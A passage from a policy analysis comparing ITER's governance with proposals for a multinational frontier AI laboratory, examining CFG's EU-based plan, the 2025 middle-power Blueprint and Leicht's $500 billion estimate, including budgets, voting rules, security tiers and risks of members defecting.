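The project has done better since 2024. ITER (2025) reported that work was somewhat ahead of the new schedule and below planned spending. In November 2026 it installed the seventh of the reactor vessel's nine modules (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). Staff morale may be worse than this progress suggests. In August 2026 the EU staff union Renouveau & Démocratie protested against a significant number of redundancies (*Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026*, 2026).

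### Russia stayed

CERN ended its cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but ITER did not. Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022) reported that Russia shipped a nine-metre magnet to France in November 2022, nine months into the war. Russia has continued to deliver parts since.

ITER's agreement has no article on expelling a member, and changing the agreement would require Russia's vote. According to Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, three members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2025 how it planned to end Russian participation, and Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded.

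Europe also needs the Russian parts. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes this reliance as a dilemma for Brussels, now that fusion is a strategic priority of the EU. *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda, calls ITER a sanctions exception for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project* reports that EU auditors warned Russia's involvement could cause delays and raise costs, which ITER disputed. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, has nevertheless admitted to "some difficulties" over the tensions.

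Russia's position may even be improving. In December 2026 the head of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, where Soviet physicists built the first tokamak, told a conference that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management. Sputnik's report also repeats the view that Russia's greatest gain from ITER was its own superconductor industry.

Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, so it lost its place when it left Euratom after Brexit. ITER now honours existing contracts with British companies but signs no new ones. Russia kept its seat despite EU sanctions because it had signed the ITER agreement itself. A government that joined a European AI laboratory through an EU programme could lose its place as Britain did if it left that programme.

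### American money

The United States has been a less steady partner than its long membership suggests. It left the project in the late 1990s, when Congress stopped funding it, and rejoined in 2003. For 2008, Congress cut the year's contribution to a small fraction of the $160 million the administration had requested. Even with a treaty in place, an international project depends on national legislatures to approve its funding on time.

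Every ITER member except the host has been free to withdraw since October 2017, but none has, including the United States. All seven members promised their support again at the Council's meeting in June 2026 (ITER, 2026). Loyalty is part of the reason, but leaving would also save little, because a member that withdraws still owes its full contribution to construction, and most of that money goes to its own factories. Withdrawing would also annoy the companies with the contracts.

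### Could the same bargain work for AI?

Europe got ITER by paying more than anyone else. If an AI laboratory used ITER's cost shares, Europe would pay about €14–16 billion of the €30–35 billion that Juijn and colleagues budgeted for computing infrastructure, and six partners would pay about €3 billion each. Partners might well demand better terms, because the host of a data centre could seize working chips and perhaps the models too, whereas the host of a half-finished reactor cannot do much with it alone. Members would want compensation for that risk, or would insist on keeping some of the computers in their own countries.

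In-kind contributions would suit some partners, such as South Korea with its memory chips, but few countries make the most important parts. If Canada contributed American processors, its industry would learn very little. Late deliveries would also do more damage than at ITER, because a chip would be nearly worthless after a five-year delay, while a magnet would still be useful.

The great powers stayed in ITER partly because each got the know-how. Sharing an AI model is technically easier than sharing fusion know-how, and a group of friendly countries could probably agree to give every member a copy. Such an agreement looks close to impossible if both the United States and China are members. The United States restricts chip exports to keep China from building the best models, and an ITER-style licence would give China the project's results. The United States could invoke the same export-control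 exception that ITER allows, but in AI the exception would cover nearly everything worth sharing.

The distant payoff mattered at least as much. No ITER member expected to sell fusion power within a decade, so none lost much by teaching the others. That is already changing. When the Commission presented its fusion strategy on 2 December 2026, the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said Europe was there "to win a global technology race", and put worldwide venture capital investment in fusion start-ups at €11.5 billion. In *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (Xinhua, 2026), ITER's deputy head, Alain Bécoulet, said China had risen from very small laboratories to become one of the world's leaders. Europe has certainly spent twenty years helping to train a competitor, though ITER does not account for all of China's progress.

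The ITER partnership has survived this new rivalry. Its members share the basic experiment and compete over the power plants that might follow. But they have also invested heavily in a machine that none of them can take home, whereas members of an AI project could leave with a copy of the model and everything they had learned.

Frontier AI has no comparable waiting period, because customers start paying for a new model as soon as its developer releases it. A government that expected its own companies to reach a result first would have little reason to share it, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have companies that could. ITER's members joined a project that none of them wanted to pay for alone, whereas the United States and China are already paying for their own AI projects.

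## The CFG plan: an EU institution with tiers for outside members

CFG's AI laboratory would begin with the EU and a few close partners, unlike ITER, whose members include rival powers. It would keep sensitive work away from countries that its members do not fully trust. Juijn and colleagues set out the laboratory's purpose and cost in 2024. CFG's 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, added a governing board, membership rules and a legal form.

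### What the laboratory would do

The laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and would build applications for problems that companies neglect. Juijn and colleagues advised against competing with American companies at their own methods, because those companies had better infrastructure and years of confidential research. They suggested running three to ten programmes on less popular approaches. These might include building systems that provably stay within set limits, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour. The laboratory could also train conventional large models to earn money and gain experience.

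CFG based its proposed research structure on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. A programme director would spend three months refining an idea and defending it to independent experts, then get five to seven years and wide freedom over grants and partners. Open programmes would fund universities and companies across Europe, while most of the sensitive ones would employ in-house teams at a central site. CFG would accept a success rate of about one in ten if the successes were important enough. It would also reserve at least a quarter of compute and staff spending for foundational research, since funding tends to shift towards work that produces quick results.

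### The budget and the sites

The €30–35 billion estimate comes from a fairly simple calculation by Juijn and colleagues, who arrived at €31.5 billion over three years:

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at about €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A percentage added to the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
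| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The energy figure looks too high, since the stated price and power demand imply about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total. A bigger problem is that the funding lasts only three years and AI chips last four on average, by CFG's own figure, so the members would soon have to pay for a second set. Even during those three years, the laboratory would spend only about €10.5 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

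Juijn and colleagues want one talent hub, in a well-connected city where researchers would like to live, and one to five compute hubs where land and reliable electricity are available. They oppose giving every member a share of the chips, because chips exchange data constantly during training and long distances slow this exchange. With five compute hubs, each would have 40,000 superchips.

Concentrating the project in a few hubs makes engineering sense but is politically awkward. If all the EU states joined with the six partners that CFG has in mind, at least 27 of the 33 members would host neither the talent hub nor a compute hub. The open programmes are meant to compensate them, since a university in Lisbon or Toronto could win a grant without a data centre nearby.

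### Two levels of security

Juijn and colleagues divide the work into two tiers, using a five-level security scale from the American think tank RAND. Most research would be in the lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, which can stop amateurs and most opportunistic professional hackers. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would contain models that pass a danger threshold, some defensive cybersecurity work, and a unit that collects reports of AI risks and warns governments. These levels can stop criminal syndicates, disloyal employees and most routine operations by the world's leading hacking organisations.

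Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable organisations, in practice mostly states. The laboratory would start without it, although Juijn and colleagues expect it might need this level as its models become more valuable. Waiting would be riskier for a laboratory with a frontier model than for an institution that has nothing a major power badly wants. Each new member would also add people and computers that an attacker could target.

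### Who would decide

A Member Representative Board would have ultimate control. Each member state would nominate one political representative, and the Commission might also have a seat to break ties. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. Major decisions would need a supermajority, with votes partly weighted by investment. The director would handle daily business and choose the other managers.

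Two expert boards would advise the politicians but could not overrule them. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. It would also draft a plan for adding checks as AI became more powerful. The Scaling and Deployment Board would recommend which programmes to expand and which models to release, and would audit compliance with the safety rules.

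CFG chose national politicians over scientists and EU officials for the top board. It argues that AI is already political, and that a board that looked neutral would only hide the political influence. Hoos and Irgens credit CERN's success partly to its founders' trust in scientists. CFG is probably right that governments would want direct control over something this expensive and sensitive. But its choice makes the laboratory a poor candidate for a neutral broker, because Beijing would have little reason to trust a body that European politicians openly control.

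### What a joining country would get

The six partners from outside the EU would be Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, the UK, Switzerland and Canada, all full members from the start. CFG chose the UK, Switzerland and Canada because they have strong AI research and could contribute substantial funds. Including them as founders would also show later applicants that the laboratory was open to outsiders. Other countries could join later as full or partial members.

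Suppose Japan applied a few years after the laboratory opened. One existing member would act as its champion and conduct the talks, a method CFG takes from a digital trade agreement involving Singapore. Japan might have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter ones for full membership. The members would then vote, and CFG suggests strategic decisions could require two supermajorities, one among all full members and one among the founders. Unlike at CERN, no single country could block Japan. CFG leaves the threshold to the founders and does not say whether an EU state could fail the membership standards.

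Japan would have to pay in either tier, and substantially more as a full member. CFG gives no amounts and no formula for dividing the cost. A 5 per cent share of the original budget would be about €1.6 billion over three years. CFG also does not say whether a late joiner would owe anything for chips the others had already bought.

As a full member, Japan could use the upper-tier models. A partial member would get only cloud products and research that is not sensitive. Even a full member might not see everything, because Juijn and colleagues would require governments to meet strict cybersecurity standards before receiving upper-tier research.

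Partial membership looks like a bad deal, because a non-member such as Japan could get much of what a partial member gets without paying a fee. Under CFG's plan, the laboratory would at first publish its models for anyone to use. It would license riskier models to approved companies and run the most dangerous ones itself, so that customers never got a copy. Universities and businesses from non-member countries could also join particular programmes under strict security rules. CFG would need to add something to partial membership, such as guaranteed computing time, to make it attractive.

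Full members would vote, and partial members apparently would not. But if Japan joined late, it could not take part in the founders' separate vote, so the founders could block a change that Japan and most other members wanted. The other members could also reject Japan's board nominee, since each nominee would need supermajority approval.

The six founders from outside the EU would be better off than Japan, but they would still be a small minority. If each member had one vote, the 27 EU states could outvote them even if major decisions required a four-fifths majority. Weighting votes by investment would help Britain, but if contributions were roughly proportional to the size of each economy, the six would still need EU allies to block a decision that required a two-thirds majority.

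Japan could receive research results, datasets and perhaps money. Reddel and Pataki's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* describes a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. The laboratory would have to cover costs of about €10 billion a year before it had a surplus, so a finance ministry has little reason to expect large dividends.

The plan's most important omission is that it does not say whether a member could keep its own copy of an upper-tier model. With a copy, a member could keep using the model after a political quarrel, even if the laboratory cut off remote access, which it could do in an afternoon. The security rules suggest that members would not get copies, because Juijn and colleagues want to store a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model) centrally and tightly limit who can access them.

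The members could also suspend Japan's vote, restrict its access or expel it. CFG lists unauthorised technology transfer and deliberate obstruction of the mission as possible grounds for expulsion. ITER's agreement has no expulsion clause. CFG has good reason to want one, but "obstruction" is vague enough to worry a country that often votes against the majority. CFG does not say whether an expelled member would get any money back or keep its licences.

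### Joint Undertaking or treaty

CFG wants the laboratory to be a Joint Undertaking, a body that EU governments create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a research programme with outside partners. The best-known example in computing is EuroHPC, which buys and runs shared supercomputers. CFG asked an advocacy group, The Good Lobby, to compare six existing models, including CERN and EuroHPC. The six did not include the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets several EU states run a shared digital project.

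The Good Lobby preferred the Joint Undertaking because it can take money from the EU, governments and companies, do commercial work, and share profits if its board agrees. CFG also expects it to be much faster to set up than a treaty, and says EuroHPC was operational ten months after the Commission proposed it.

The gap in speed may be smaller than this suggests. CERN's convention took effect about 15 months after it opened for signature, and ITER's agreement 11 months after the members signed it. Most of the delay came earlier, while governments argued over terms and sites. EU states can skip some of that negotiation because they have already ratified the treaty that provides for Joint Undertakings, but they would still have to agree on who pays and who hosts. Governments can also start work before a treaty takes effect, as CERN's founders did with a provisional council.

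EuroHPC started quickly but hired slowly. In 2023, about five years after its launch, it had 36 staff, while CFG's laboratory would need 3,000. CFG blames restrictive hiring rules. It says EuroHPC adopted them voluntarily, but EuroHPC's founding regulation requires it to follow the EU's staff rules. To avoid those rules, CFG's laboratory would need EU governments to write an exception into its founding law.

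For countries outside the EU, the biggest difference between a Joint Undertaking and a body founded by treaty is who can change the rules. CFG wants these countries to be equal partners, and points out that Britain belongs to EuroHPC as an associated country, a non-EU state that pays to take part in EU research programmes under an agreement. Britain can have a seat on a Joint Undertaking's board, but EU governments adopt and amend the law that sets the board's powers. Changing a treaty that Britain had joined would normally require its consent.

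The EU recently amended EuroHPC's law to add the AI gigafactories. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2025) adjusted participating states' voting rights on gigafactories and tightened the safeguards on companies and other bodies from countries outside EuroHPC, to protect the EU's security and autonomy. The European Parliament wanted to exclude such bodies from gigafactory consortia, with case-by-case exceptions. The Commission's proposal, published by EU Monitor, required a gigafactory's host to be in an EU member state, which would rule out Britain as a host even though it belongs to EuroHPC. EU governments could write more generous rules for a new laboratory, but they and the other EU institutions favoured these rules when the stated goal was sovereignty.

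CFG doesn't say whose courts or budget rules would apply. A Joint Undertaking is an EU body, so it comes under the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg and follows financial rules based on the EU's own, and the European Court of Auditors checks its accounts each year. If Canada challenged one of the laboratory's decisions, a court without a Canadian judge would hear the case. The founders of a treaty organisation could instead agree on neutral arbitration and write their own budget rules.

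The EU's rules also affect how much the members pay. Under the regulation amending EuroHPC (EUR-Lex), other members should at least match any additional EU money for gigafactories. If the same rule applied to CFG, governments and companies would have to provide at least €15.75 billion of its original budget. They might get part-ownership in return. The Commission's 2020 proposal for EuroHPC allows participating states to co-own supercomputers with the undertaking (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*, 2020). Co-ownership would reassure Japan only a little if the machines were in Germany.

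A Joint Undertaking is a reasonable choice for a European laboratory that wants a few foreign partners. A treaty looks better for a project that hopes to become international, because it would give outside members rights that the EU could not change without their consent.

### Sovereignty for whom?

CFG says the laboratory has to strengthen the EU's economy and security to justify its existence, and that it should reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology. A Canadian or Japanese government helping to pay for this would want enough control to be sure that it was reducing its own dependence too, and any control it gained would leave the EU with less.

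CFG answers that carefully chosen outsiders would make Europe stronger by bringing money and talent, and that working together would build trust. It adds that countries that help develop a system are more likely to use it, and that strict access rules would protect the sensitive work. As evidence, it cites Canada's €99.3 million contribution to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and Britain's membership of EuroHPC.

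These examples show that outsiders will pay for European research, but they are little evidence of how well members would share control of a powerful AI model. Canada's contribution equals about 0.3 per cent of the laboratory's original budget, and Horizon Europe mostly funds ordinary research. Sharing would be harder if the model were unusually good at finding security flaws in software. EU governments might want to keep it for their own agencies, while Canada, having paid its share, would expect the same access. Under CFG's rules, the EU states would probably win a vote on the question.

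CFG's answer is still fairly convincing for the founders. Canada now depends on American companies that give it no vote, so a minority vote in an EU institution would be an improvement. Switzerland has more reason to be wary, since the EU has shut it out of research programmes during a political dispute. The argument is weakest for late joiners and partial members, who would have less influence and could lose their access. CFG could help them by copying ITER, where licences remain valid after a member leaves, though that would be hard to reconcile with its strict controls on the most sensitive models.

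### CFG's position in 2026

*Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* (Reddel and Pataki, October 2024) argued that the EU could still take the lead in developing trustworthy models. In its 2026 policy options, CFG says that some of the assumptions in that article and the 2025 blueprint have changed because AI has developed so quickly. One purpose of the laboratory is now to help Europe understand frontier models that others build and check foreign companies' safety claims.

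The 2026 version is better for outsiders. Japan and South Korea could join from the start, which would presumably give them a part in the founders' vote. CFG now describes a jointly governed international institution modelled on CERN, and its outline does not mention a Joint Undertaking. The plan keeps the board of member representatives and the independent expert boards. If each country had one vote, the EU states would still have 27 of 35, enough for a two-thirds majority.

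CFG gives no new budget, though it insists that a small or scattered effort would have little influence. It suggests the computing power might come from the gigafactories. This would save money but could bring back the restrictions on outsiders, because the laboratory would then depend on centres the EU is building for its own sovereignty.

CFG also treats the laboratory as less pressing than several cheaper measures. It gives the laboratory two stars out of three for urgency and rates it among the hardest of its proposals to implement. Safety research gets three stars, and CFG wants some of its funding to go through existing bodies such as the European Research Council, which can pay it out sooner. According to CFG's summary, the laboratory would train "sovereign models" and anchor partnerships with countries such as Japan and South Korea, which would want to know whether the models would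 belong to them too.

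## A coalition of middle powers: the 2025 Blueprint and the $500 billion estimate

Unlike CFG's plan, which starts with an EU institution and adds outside members, two other plans start with a coalition of middle powers, in which Europe would be the largest of several founders. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle powers could build frontier models together by pooling their computers, researchers and data. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, as well as Hoos of Cairne and Negele, who was lead author on the study of Europe and AGI.

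*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote the essay in June 2026, days after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model. The essay is intended for some readers as a plan and for others as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that defeats an idea by showing what it would require. Leicht expects none of it to happen and would rather see middle powers negotiate reliable access to American models, but thinks sceptics have dismissed the alternative too quickly.

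### Dependency or weakness

According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Their source is a database of chip clusters, which in October 2025 listed the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. No such list is complete, so the shares are more useful than the totals.

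A country without a frontier model of its own can buy access to an American or Chinese one, which the 2025 Blueprint calls dependency. The seller's government could copy sensitive data, cut off the service or keep the best version for itself. A business can change supplier, but citizens cannot opt out of a tax office or health service that runs on a foreign model. The country could instead use foreign models as little as possible. The Blueprint calls this weakness, because countries that use AI freely would pull ahead in productivity, science and military power.

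They compare four ways of getting access to frontier AI:

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but several months behind | No, the supplier can restrict or end access | Cheap at first, expensive later |
| Adopt open models, which anyone can download | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Cheap |
| Support national champions | No, efforts are too scattered | Partly, and foreigners may own much of the company | Expensive for each country |
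| Form a multinational partnership | Achievable | Yes, with guaranteed access | Members share the cost |

The first three rows describe things countries already do. Abecassis and colleagues took that comparison from a proposal by the Public AI Network and added the fourth row, which describes something nobody has tried. A plan will usually look better than existing practice if the comparison assumes the plan works. The table would be fairer if it included the partnership's chance of failing.

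The ratings in the sovereignty column are also generous. A note to the table says that all four strategies need computing power, which in practice means American chips. A partnership would still gain some protection, because a company can switch off a rented model overnight, while a chip already in a Finnish data centre would keep working if Washington banned the sale of new ones. Chips last about four years, so members would have some time to react to a ban, though they would fall further behind each year.

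The row on open models was debatable when it appeared, since Abecassis and colleagues mention elsewhere that open models lag closed ones by only three months for certain capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured an average lag of four months from January 2026. If the gap stayed that small, open models would be a cheap option for most countries. But when the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index in October, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12, although the change of tests may explain part of the increase. Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to stop companies from releasing the most capable open models. Because many of the best open models are Chinese, the Chinese government would decide whether much of the world gets access to them.

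### Pooling compute and data

The economic case for pooling is the one that CFG makes, that members can share the fixed cost of training. Abecassis and colleagues project how fast that fixed cost will grow:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster of chips | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

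The top row starts from the $480 million it cost to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year. The bottom row starts from the cost of the cluster used to train Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9 each year. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the method is crude, and other people's guesses are higher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

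Ten countries could split the cost of a $6.6 billion training run with little difficulty. But the table covers only one run and excludes salaries, and a leading company may do several runs a year, along with many failed experiments. Abecassis and colleagues expect the infrastructure to cost tens of billions of dollars and think no single middle power could keep up for long without something like a war economy.

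Most of the computers Abecassis and colleagues have in mind are in the EU. Jupiter, a German supercomputer, has 24,000 AI chips, and France was due to get a comparable machine, Alice Recoque, in 2026. The largest addition would come from five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each, which Abecassis and colleagues expected by 2027. Together these would give the coalition over half a million chips, more than CFG's laboratory would have. However, existing users of the supercomputers would have to give up some of their computing time, and the chips would be spread across several countries. Abecassis and colleagues say that methods for training one model across distant sites are improving, but concede that having the chips in one place is still an advantage.

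Data is probably the easiest of the three resources to pool. Most of the text developers need is already on the public internet. The main expense is paying experts to label examples and correct answers, and a coalition could pay for this once and share the results. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said at a May 2026 panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Europe's 'Middle Powers' Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026) that Europe has unusual industrial datasets that could make it competitive in particular sectors. Those datasets would help a laboratory build good industrial tools but would do less for a general-purpose frontier model.

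### Who the 87 researchers are

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They suggest a coalition could "call home" many of these researchers.

According to a note, the count is based on the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, in October 2025. Public biographies showed where each person came from and where they worked, and a researcher counted if either place was outside the two leading countries.

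This test is very loose. Someone who was born in London, moved to California at 25 and has worked there for thirty years is one of the 87. So is an American professor in Toronto, or a Russian or Iranian at an American company, although neither Russia nor Iran would belong to the coalition. The figure means only that 13 of the 100 both come from the United States or China and work in one of them. It doesn't show how many of the 87 already work in a likely member country or how many of the rest would move, which a recruiter would want to know.

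Citations are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model today. They accumulate over a career, so they favour people whose best-known papers are old. The leading companies rely more on trade secrets than on patents, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, so the engineers with the most valuable knowledge may have published little of it. Negele and colleagues looked at where people work and concluded that little of the top AI talent is in Europe. The two findings are compatible, since a region can produce many excellent researchers and lose most of them.

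Leicht instead wants engineers who have recently worked at a frontier company. They would bring its unpublished techniques with them, which Leicht calls a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. This approach may stop working, because frontier companies increasingly keep their teams apart and rely on AI agents that others cannot hire away.

### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht warns that the figures are informed guesses and should be right only to within an order of magnitude. The parts add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

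| Item | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, using 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | $80 billion | Energy subsidies, payments to host regions, and dividends for people the project harms |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,000 people, including seven founders |
| Existing companies | $25 billion | Buying about half of the middle powers' AI sector |
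| Temporary compute | $25 billion | Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers |
| Energy | $13 billion | Electricity, power stations and improvements to the grid |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | American coding agents for the first 18 months |

Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation CFG also used in its budget. Leicht got the 3 million figure by assuming the project would need about as much compute as one major American laboratory had scheduled. The project would need less compute to serve customers, since it would have few at first, but perhaps more for research. The power demand is more than ten times the 470 megawatts CFG planned for.

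The estimate is far higher than the few million dollars Chinese companies have reported spending to train good models, because those reports cover only the final training run. Leicht argues that a laboratory also needs compute for the experiments before that run, for further training after it, and for the AI agents that now write much of a laboratory's code. The project would have no good coding agents of its own at the start, so it would depend on other companies' agents. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones, so the project would have to find another American supplier willing to help a competitor.

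Leicht's budget differs most from CFG's on staff. Both plans employ about 3,000 people, but CFG allowed an average of €500,000 a year each, while Leicht's total averages about $5 million. Leicht would match American salaries, replace the company shares that recruits would give up, and guarantee each founder hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of this looks too high even on Leicht's own assumptions. The plan sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the stated $5–8 million a year each, they would cost only $3–5 billion over four years.

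The electricity budget looks too low. Leicht allows $3 billion for electricity over the whole period, but a project drawing 5 gigawatts would spend about €3 billion a year at the price CFG used, €0.07 per kilowatt-hour. The data centres would open gradually, which explains some of the difference. Neither correction matters much, because chips and buildings account for more than half the total cost.

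Leicht more or less calls the $80 billion for political support a package of bribes. Voters would be paying for a technology that many of them fear, while data centres competed with their homes and factories for electricity. CFG's plan and the Blueprint include nothing comparable. A project that needed the support of several parliaments for four years would probably have to spend something on political support, though nobody can say whether $80 billion is the right amount.

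Governments would pay most of the cost and in return own the company, as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus. The company would have strong leaders, and each member would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company on its government's behalf. Leicht would take on staff from companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but would not build on either company, because neither has come close to the frontier.

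Leicht would spread the project across countries, with offices in several cities and data centres in places with spare electricity, such as Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and France. This would bring jobs to several members and make it harder for any one of them to take over the project.

### Who would join, and who might leave

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain would bring AI talent and a capable civil service, and Japan and South Korea would bring money and a strong position in the semiconductor supply chain. But Leicht doubts that any of these three could be relied on to join, because of their relations with Washington and need for security guarantees. They would have an open invitation, but joining later would cost more. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full votes, much like CFG's partial members.

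Washington could weaken the coalition by offering just one member large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht names Britain as the most likely target, since its security ties to the United States are close enough for it to qualify for such an offer. If one member left, the cost for the rest would rise, and they would see that better terms were available elsewhere.

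Leicht's answer is for members to irreversibly commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. A government that left early would also lose its stake in the company.

Suppose Canada has paid $15 billion of the $20 billion it promised, and Washington offers it benefits worth $10 billion to leave. If Canada could get its money back, leaving would be worth $30 billion: the $10 billion offer, the $15 billion refund and the $5 billion it would no longer have to pay. Without a refund, leaving would be worth only $15 billion, so Canada would stay if it valued its place in the project at more than that.

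The weakness of this arrangement is that Canada's place is worth only what Canada expects the project to achieve. If the first model disappointed, Canada might value its place at $2 billion and leave to save the remaining $5 billion, even without an American offer. Members could prevent this by paying everything at the start, but few parliaments would approve that for an untested project, and a hesitant government such as Japan's would be even less likely to join.

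When a member leaves, its money is easier to keep than the infrastructure it hosts. If Australia hosted a fifth of the chips and then left, the other members could keep Australia's cash but would have trouble recovering their chips. This is less of a problem for ITER, whose host cannot withdraw. Leicht's wide distribution of data centres protects the project from one dominant host, but it means several members could leave with valuable infrastructure.

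The coalition would also need a way to keep buying American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield," in which members would withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need if Washington blocked sales to the project. Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. The threat would be much stronger if it included East Asian memory chips, but Leicht does not expect South Korea or Japan to join. Making the threat would also end any prospect of Europe acting as a neutral broker, because Washington would hardly trust a mediator that was threatening its chip supply.

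Abecassis and colleagues say much less about defection. They argue that middle powers share an interest in sovereignty and in protecting their way of life, and they leave the terms of membership to the founders. These shared interests give countries a reason to start a coalition but do not stop a member from taking a better deal. But the partnership's divisions could help the rest of the world. Abecassis and colleagues point out that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a technology from everyone else, while a single country faces few such obstacles.

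### How far behind Europe is

Mistral Large 4 is Europe's best model in late 2026. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it is the best model from outside the United States and China but ranks below open models from four Chinese companies.

The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 26, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the leading model, from Anthropic, 65. The top Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 in October 2026. Mistral's model is far behind the leader, though its score does not mean that it is only 40 per cent as capable.

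The results were similar in March on the Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers. Stanford HAI (2026) lists six companies in the Arena's top tier that month, four American and two Chinese.

The gap is harder to estimate in months. Negele and colleagues put Europe's lag at 6 to 12 months, based on research that ended in November 2025. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Mistral's model is behind several Chinese ones, so Europe's lag is probably closer to 12 months than 6, and could be longer.

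The trend and the price are more encouraging. Mistral Medium 3.5, an earlier model, scores only 5 on the same index. Mistral Large 4 costs about $2 per test task, compared with almost $27 for Claude Fable 5.2, so a ministry with a million routine forms to process might well prefer it. Mistral also reports that the model scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and repairing a real software flaw. That ranking is less impressive because some leading American models scored close to zero by refusing the task, but a defender whose supplier's model refuses to help has a good reason to want another one.

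### Can new methods replace scale?

Abecassis and colleagues do not think the coalition has to match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost through better design. They also think further progress, for example in reasoning, may require new algorithms more than larger versions of current models. The partnership would therefore fund many small, exploratory projects and a few large training runs. It could take risks that companies avoid because it would have no shareholders expecting a profit.

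Leicht thinks new methods are a reasonable part of a portfolio but a poor foundation for a national strategy. Only one approach has produced a frontier model, and it requires enormous amounts of compute. A company with more chips can also test more ideas, so it is more likely to find a better method first. Leicht counts LawZero, Bengio's own research organisation, among the long shots.

The record so far supports Leicht. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, even though Chinese developers have had years, plenty of talent and a strong incentive to make the most of fewer chips. DeepSeek has shown how to follow the frontier cheaply, but not how to lead it. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Blackwell chips, and Leicht wants almost 800 times as many. The model is a remarkable achievement for the money, but it left Europe 39 points behind.

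A better method may still exist, but a coalition that found one would have trouble keeping it to itself. The researchers who would bring American techniques to Europe could just as easily take European ones back, and an American company could then apply them with far more chips. The coalition's advantage might last only months unless it had enough compute to exploit its discovery quickly.

From September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, which uses a different scale from the Artificial Analysis index. Leicht hopes the project could release a frontier model about two years after launch. If the frontier kept rising at that rate, the project would have to aim 28 points above the best model available at launch. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the frontier will keep moving and that the coalition would probably need much more investment to keep up.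 Their plan is therefore closer to Leicht's than its examples suggest, but it doesn't estimate the total cost.

### Would second place be worth having?

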